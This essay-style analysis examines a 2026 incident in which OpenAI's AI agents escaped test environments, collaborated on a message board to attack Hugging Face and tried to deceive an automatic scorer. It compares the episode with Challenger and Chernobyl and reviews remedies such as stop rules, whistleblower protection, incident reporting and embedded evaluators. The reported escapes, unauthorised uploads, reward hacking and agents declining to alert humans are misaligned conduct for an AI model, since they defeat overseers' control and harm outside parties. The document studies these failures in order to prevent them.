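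Many security specialists see a more ordinary failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely agree in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach if OpenAI had used them adequately. They add that these methods will not stay sufficient as agents improve, so control needs more research as well as more discipline. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In its defence, OpenAI says that it had tested the environment and that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. That is a reasonable excuse for the first escape in May but a poor one for the escape in July, because by then OpenAI had seen agents get out and had still left the tests unmonitored.

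Researchers who study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, are more worried about the agents themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some noted in their written reasoning that this was outside their task but carried on. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers, and most were trying to learn how an automatic scorer would judge them so that they could deceive it. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

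Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though this was only an impression. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no laboratory had a robust solution to these problems. Anthropic competes with OpenAI but had reported similar incidents of its own, so Perez was not simply criticising a rival.

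OpenAI's own data supports both the security explanation and the alignment explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing or flagging the impossible tasks would have been an ordinary precaution.

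OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, so their conduct depended heavily on the test setup. But if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, up to seven would still have joined, and a single agent had started the main message board. This calculation is rough because the agents influenced one another, but it suggests that good precautions would not have made the models safe.

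The dispute has the same structure as the arguments of 1986. The *Challenger* disaster involved a faulty joint and a bad decision to launch, and Chernobyl involved a dangerous reactor and a badly run test. Investigators of both eventually decided they had to explain the machine and the organisation together. An alignment failure explains why OpenAI's agents tried to get out, and poor security explains why they succeeded, but neither explains why the company kept testing after its staff had noticed.

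The normalisation of deviance is a plausible explanation for the missed warnings, but there is little direct evidence for it. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means, as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier models. Staff who see models cheat every week could easily have taken the message board for one more example. But Vaughan's theory describes a standard that loosens through repeated reviews, and NASA took more than eight years to get from the first leaking joint to the accident. Only about six and a half weeks passed between the May observation and the breach. OpenAI's responses also became stronger as the evidence got worse. Staff let the run continue in June, took the affected service offline on 5 July and shut down the tests on 19 July, whereas NASA raised the amount of damage it would accept. OpenAI had not relaxed its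 monitoring of these tests either, since its main monitors had never covered them.

OpenAI itself raised the possibility of hindsight bias. It wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. By writing "should", OpenAI admitted a fault, not only that an earlier response had been possible.

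Hindsight affects some of the warnings more than others. The June alert is the hardest to judge fairly without knowing how many similar alerts on-call staff had handled and how many of those were false alarms. The May observation is easier, because agents were reaching the internet without permission during tests, which was a problem whatever happened next. Judging the employees' emails depends least on hindsight, because nobody had to foresee the attack on Hugging Face to see the value of monitoring powerful models while their safeguards were off.

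There is good evidence of production pressure and structural secrecy at OpenAI, but not yet that people there gradually came to see danger as normal. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, had a simpler explanation, which he gave to The New York Times and 杨 summarised. He thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown enormously in four years and cared more about beating its competitors than protecting its systems. If he is right, OpenAI was more like Uber's self-driving division, which never built a proper safety organisation, than like NASA, which had one and let it decay.

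### What the outside investigators could examine

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The company invited outsiders in, but on much narrower terms than the Rogers Commission had. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

| | Rogers Commission | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | President Reagan, though the commission chose not to review budgets | OpenAI |
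| Time | 120 days for the full inquiry | Six days on OpenAI's premises, originally two |
| Main evidence | More than 160 interviews and almost 6,300 documents | About 1,300 records of agents' work and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Subject | The cause of the accident and the decision to launch | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the May observation and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The June alert fell within those dates, but nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The investigators therefore could not test the company's account of who had known what. Testing that kind of account was the Rogers Commission's most important contribution on the human side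 of the *Challenger* accident.

OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and wrote that this had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their findings. The Rogers Commission relied heavily on NASA's staff, but it did not need NASA's permission to investigate.

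The inquiry was more like the Vienna meeting of August 1986, where international experts had to work from what the Soviet delegation chose to give them. METR and Redwood had better access than those experts, because they received large amounts of raw data and OpenAI supplied more when they pointed out gaps. The data was too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the breach. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. By contrast, the Rogers Commission had asked NASA in 1986 to keep anyone involved in the launch decision off its internal investigating teams.

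Before the findings came out, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. State prosecutors may find out more, since they can investigate without being invited. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Legal files were decisive after Chernobyl, when Steinberg found the reactor's recorded data in the criminal case files.

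## Remedies taken from the two accidents and tried at AI companies

The spaceflight and nuclear power industries took five main remedies from their accidents: authority to stop work, protection for dissenters, shared incident reports, outside inspection, and proof of safety before an operation goes ahead. AI developers and lawmakers now have some version of all five, though much of this dates from after July 2026. Disasters are too rare to show statistically which remedies prevent them, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

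### Authority to stop work

After losing *Columbia*, NASA gave its chief engineer and its safety chief a say in each launch, independent of the shuttle programme. In June 2006 both voted against flying *Discovery* because foam might still break off the tank. They could object but not stop the launch, and NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew safely.

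The reform looked more effective in early 2009, when managers postponed *Discovery*'s next launch by about a month while they investigated a valve fault. A valve in another shuttle's hydrogen system had chipped on the previous flight. That shuttle returned safely, but engineers could not yet show what a larger fragment might do. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA had kept flying despite similarly ambiguous O-ring faults on successful flights.

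At Chernobyl, the crew had a stop button, but pressing it was dangerous. Soviet engineers redesigned the control rods of the remaining RBMKs and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added a fast shutdown system that takes about 2.5 seconds. Extra absorbers and richer fuel reduced the void effect to less than 1 β. RBMKs then ran for decades without another runaway. This is good evidence for the hardware changes but little evidence about whether operators felt freer to shut a reactor down.

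OpenAI adopted a stopping rule in August 2026. According to OpenAI, if staff cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Marshall's managers had put it on Thiokol's engineers, who opposed the launch. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue.

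An incident the next month tested these arrangements. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after 2.5 hours. If the alert was in the highest category, they exceeded the limit by about two hours. The response was still far quicker than in July, when OpenAI took a week to notice the breach. After the September incident, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

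OpenAI has since made stopping less dependent on individual researchers. If a model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically. The 35-second cut-off system, called the "Control Room", acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, frontier models in research lose their output too. This is a sensible design, but the cut-off takes only 35 seconds and stopping the work in September took 2.5 hours, so most of the delay evidently came from people deciding what to do.

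The clearest case of an AI launch stopped on safety grounds is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, and conceded that its stricter requirements slow releases.

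This decision is better evidence against the normalisation of deviance than the August pauses were. The pauses came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results that a less careful company might have explained away. But after only a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Outsiders would need both models' results, measured against the same standard, to know whether the model had improved or OpenAI had loosened its standard.

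Authority to stop also helps little if everyone assumes someone else will use it. Teams of AI agents may have this problem too. In the July breach, several agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Naming one agent in each team as safety lead might help, and it would be easy to try.

A human safety lead would have a harder job, because people have careers to protect and can be pressured as Thiokol's engineers were. But it would be clear who was responsible. Steinberg's commission found that this was unclear in the Soviet nuclear industry.

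### Protected dissent

Thiokol gave Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly lesser duties after they testified about the *Challenger* launch. The Rogers Commission and members of Congress objected, and McDonald later led the redesign of the booster joint. Most dissenters cannot count on a presidential commission to defend them, so in 1987 NASA set up a confidential reporting system. A contractor ran it and removed the names of the people who used it.

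The system existed when foam struck *Columbia* in 2003, but it did not help. Rodney Rocha, the engineer who led the damage assessment, wrote an email calling the refusal to get pictures of the wing "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. A confidential channel works better for a fault that persists for years than for a decision due within days, and it does not remove the fear of bypassing a manager.

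The nuclear industry provides a worse example. In 2000 an American inspector, Kei Sugaoka, told Japan's government that records of cracks at the Fukushima Daiichi plant had been falsified. Regulators gave the plant's owner, TEPCO, information that identified him. Two years later the company admitted to widespread falsification, and by April 2003 it had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection. But the regulators had shown other potential informants that they might be exposed too.

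California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some AI company staff since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, either to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter.

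The protection has two gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The two OpenAI employees who complained about weak monitoring might have struggled to show that their concern met this threshold, just as Boisjoly could not quantify his.

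The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance with the act. Under the code, they should tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so staff there depend on the state's general labour law.

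None of this would have changed much at OpenAI before July, because the employees' emails had already reached top executives but had not received an answer that dealt with their concern. Requiring executives to reply to safety objections in writing, and to copy the reply to the board, would suit that case better than adding another channel. NASA came close to this in its 2006 dispute, when the two objectors recorded their reasons alongside their signatures.

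### Shared incident reports

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until 28 April 1986, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect within weeks. Under the convention, a state whose accident may affect other countries must immediately tell them, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where.

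The convention has no penalties, and states can evade it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that no country had reported releasing. Masson and colleagues (2019) traced it to the southern Urals and considered the Mayak nuclear complex a likely source, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts were too small to harm people in most of Europe. The episode shows that the duty to report a release works best when neighbouring countries can detect it themselves.

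In May 1989 the operators of nuclear plants met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which circulates reports of faults and sends teams to review one another's plants. Sharing these reports addressed a failure that had mattered at Chernobyl, where the staff did not know what had caused the earlier accident at Leningrad. According to WANO, the rate of automatic emergency shutdowns fell by more than half between 1990 and 2005, though better equipment and stricter regulators probably account for some of that improvement.

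Organisations that receive a report may not act on it. After a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999, European operators strengthened their defences. James Acton and Mark Hibbs argued in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that Japan's operator and regulator should have learned from this European practice before the 2011 tsunami.

AI companies have no equivalent of WANO's reporting system, but OpenAI began publishing reports of its own incidents in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure, in which any employee may flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders. By November, the internal Safety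 Advisory Group was settling such disagreements.

Some of the first cases show why it would have been better to start earlier. In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded data to public file-hosting services without asking the user. Another case involved the message board that agents later used in the July breach. If the uploads had been published earlier, other developers could have looked for the same behaviour 11 months sooner, though it would be hindsight to say that this would have prevented the breach.

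Legal duties are narrower than OpenAI's voluntary policy in some respects and stricter in others.

| Rule | Incidents covered | Deadline for the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
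| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |

It is doubtful whether California's law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt, so the breach would have to be reported only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also exempts behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking but not an escape, so lawyers could argue either side. The European code covers such a breach more clearly.

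The three also lack the main duty in the 1986 convention, which is to warn the affected country. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and the EU's go mainly to its AI Office. OpenAI could have filed every report on time and still left Australia uninformed for 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach. Governments could add a duty to warn without settling any harder question about AI, and developers have little reason to oppose it.

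Enforcement has barely begun. In February a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to EconoTimes, California's attorney general sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

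### Outside inspectors

WANO's review teams consist of staff from other plants, and their reports are confidential, which encourages operators to admit problems but prevents the public from checking whether they fix them. Joseph Rees studied the American version, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The industry had founded INPO after Three Mile Island. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, and its owner then took INPO's criticisms seriously. Rees concluded that private inspection depended on having a government regulator to back it up.

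Something similar happened at NASA. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just finished chairing the agency's outside safety panel, told Congress that he had never been as worried about the shuttle's safety as he was then. The panel could give advice but could not ground the shuttle, and *Columbia* was lost ten months later. Blomberg was worried about long-term investment, not the foam that damaged *Columbia*'s wing, so his warning is better evidence that the panel lacked power than that it foresaw the accident.

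In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that their access was almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the aim is to close the gap between what the company understands and what its evaluators understand. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the developer they assess.

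METR's first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

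Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI too would give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
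- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment evaluations.
- **Goodfire** analyses the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the terms fall well short of what an employee gets. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and can redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, controls the rest of its report and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

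Another restriction seems more serious. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. An internal research model did most of the hacking in July, so the public report will leave out the type of model that caused OpenAI's worst incident. The board's safety committee will get the full version.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without OpenAI's approval approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff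 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it would have hampered an inquiry like the Rogers Commission's, which learned much of what happened on the eve of the launch from individual engineers contradicting their employers. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge, which seems a fair assessment.

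These arrangements reach the right stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July breach, which arose much earlier. But the evaluators still depend on the companies' goodwill. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, that its need for good relations had affected the process. It had let companies withdraw without publicity, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central. METR also lacks the backing that INPO had from a regulator with the power to close a plant.

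### Proof of safety before proceeding

NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger*. Thiokol gave each field joint a third O-ring, a metal lip to stop the joint opening, and heaters to keep it warm. Before the next launch, the company fired a full-size motor with flaws deliberately cut into its seals to show that the joint would survive them. The shuttle flew 110 more missions, and no field joint failed. The redesign probably had the best result of any reform after 1986, and it addressed a specific fault that engineers could measure and reproduce.

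Nuclear regulators demand broader proof. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 largely in response to Chernobyl, requires a comprehensive safety assessment before anyone builds or starts a plant. The quality of an assessment depends on its assumptions and on the people who challenge them. Japan had joined the convention, but Fukushima Daiichi's assessments badly underestimated the tsunami that struck the plant.

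*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea to training. OpenAI wants the documentation to cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past misbehaviour. A model must now also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

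Including past misbehaviour is an improvement on NASA's readiness reviews, where the history of erosion shrank to a line or two. Deciding what counts as proof is harder. After the July breach, an expert told Fortune (2026) that the wording of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold left room for dispute. The threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody could say for certain whether the flaws the agents had exploited qualified. A company that has to prove safety only above a threshold has a reason to interpret it narrowly.

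An independent critic can test a company's safety argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, and METR published its findings. Thiokol's managers had no such reviewer when they signed their recommendation to launch Challenger. But METR's review did not shift the burden of proof, because its finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

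OpenAI now wants rivals to face the same test. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it suggested that all developers show adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. Shared rules would weaken the argument that a careful company just falls behind. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass, and competitors are most likely to disagree on these points.

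### An independent AI accident investigator

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access they would need. They would run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, they would retrain models without parts of the data to see what caused the behaviour. METR thought this might take weeks or months.

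The inquiry that OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to conduct was much narrower, so the proposal needs legal powers to work. The obvious model is the NTSB, which can demand evidence, publishes its findings and does not regulate the industries it investigates. American law also bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. An AI company facing California's lawsuit and subpoenas from other states has good reason to say as little as possible, so an investigator with the NTSB's protections might get franker answers than a prosecutor. Prosecutors would still be needed where a company had lied.

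The closest precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the American government created in 2022 to bring officials and industry experts together to study major breaches. Although the board could not compel evidence, it reported in 2024 on how Chinese hackers had entered Microsoft's email systems and called the company's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the government dismissed all the board's members. A board that Congress had established, with its own staff and budget, would have been harder to disband.

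An investigator would also face practical objections. AI misbehaves so often that it would have to choose a few cases, and METR alone has documented 44. It should include near misses, because waiting for deaths would repeat the pattern of 1986. The investigator would also hold valuable secrets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments, partly to investigate incidents, which suggests that a capable body is affordable. Finding skilled staff willing to leave AI companies would probably be harder than raising the money.

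On balance, the case for an official investigator is strong. Nearly everything outsiders know about the missed warnings of May and June comes from OpenAI, and an investigator could have examined those months without OpenAI's consent. An investigator would make it harder for a company to write the only full account of an accident, though it would not prevent the first accident of a given kind.

### When a company follows every procedure

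Most of the remedies above are procedures, so they face the objection, which Barkett and colleagues took from Vaughan, that a company can follow every procedure and still come to accept danger.

A completed safety case can still leave out serious dangers. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing it had missed serious dangers because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork.

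OpenAI's 30-minute rule could weaken in the same way. If one severe alert in 100 is real, a team that dismisses every alert has a 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, chance of making no mistakes in the first 50. In that case, its members would have met every deadline and come to believe that alerts are meaningless.

The best reply is that some procedures rely less than others on the judgement that is drifting. In Marshall's reviews, the same engineers decided each time whether the latest damage was acceptable. A default that stops work until someone disproves the danger is harder to weaken, and an automatic pause is harder still, because someone has to change the rule openly. NASA's 2009 postponement also shows that an organisation can relearn to take an ambiguous fault seriously, at least for a time after a disaster.

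Outside evaluators can also count signs of drift. They could sample the alerts that staff dismissed, check how many were rightly dismissed, and compare the reasons staff gave this month with those given a year earlier. METR's access at OpenAI includes the monitoring records from the company's largest training run, so it may already be able to do some of this.
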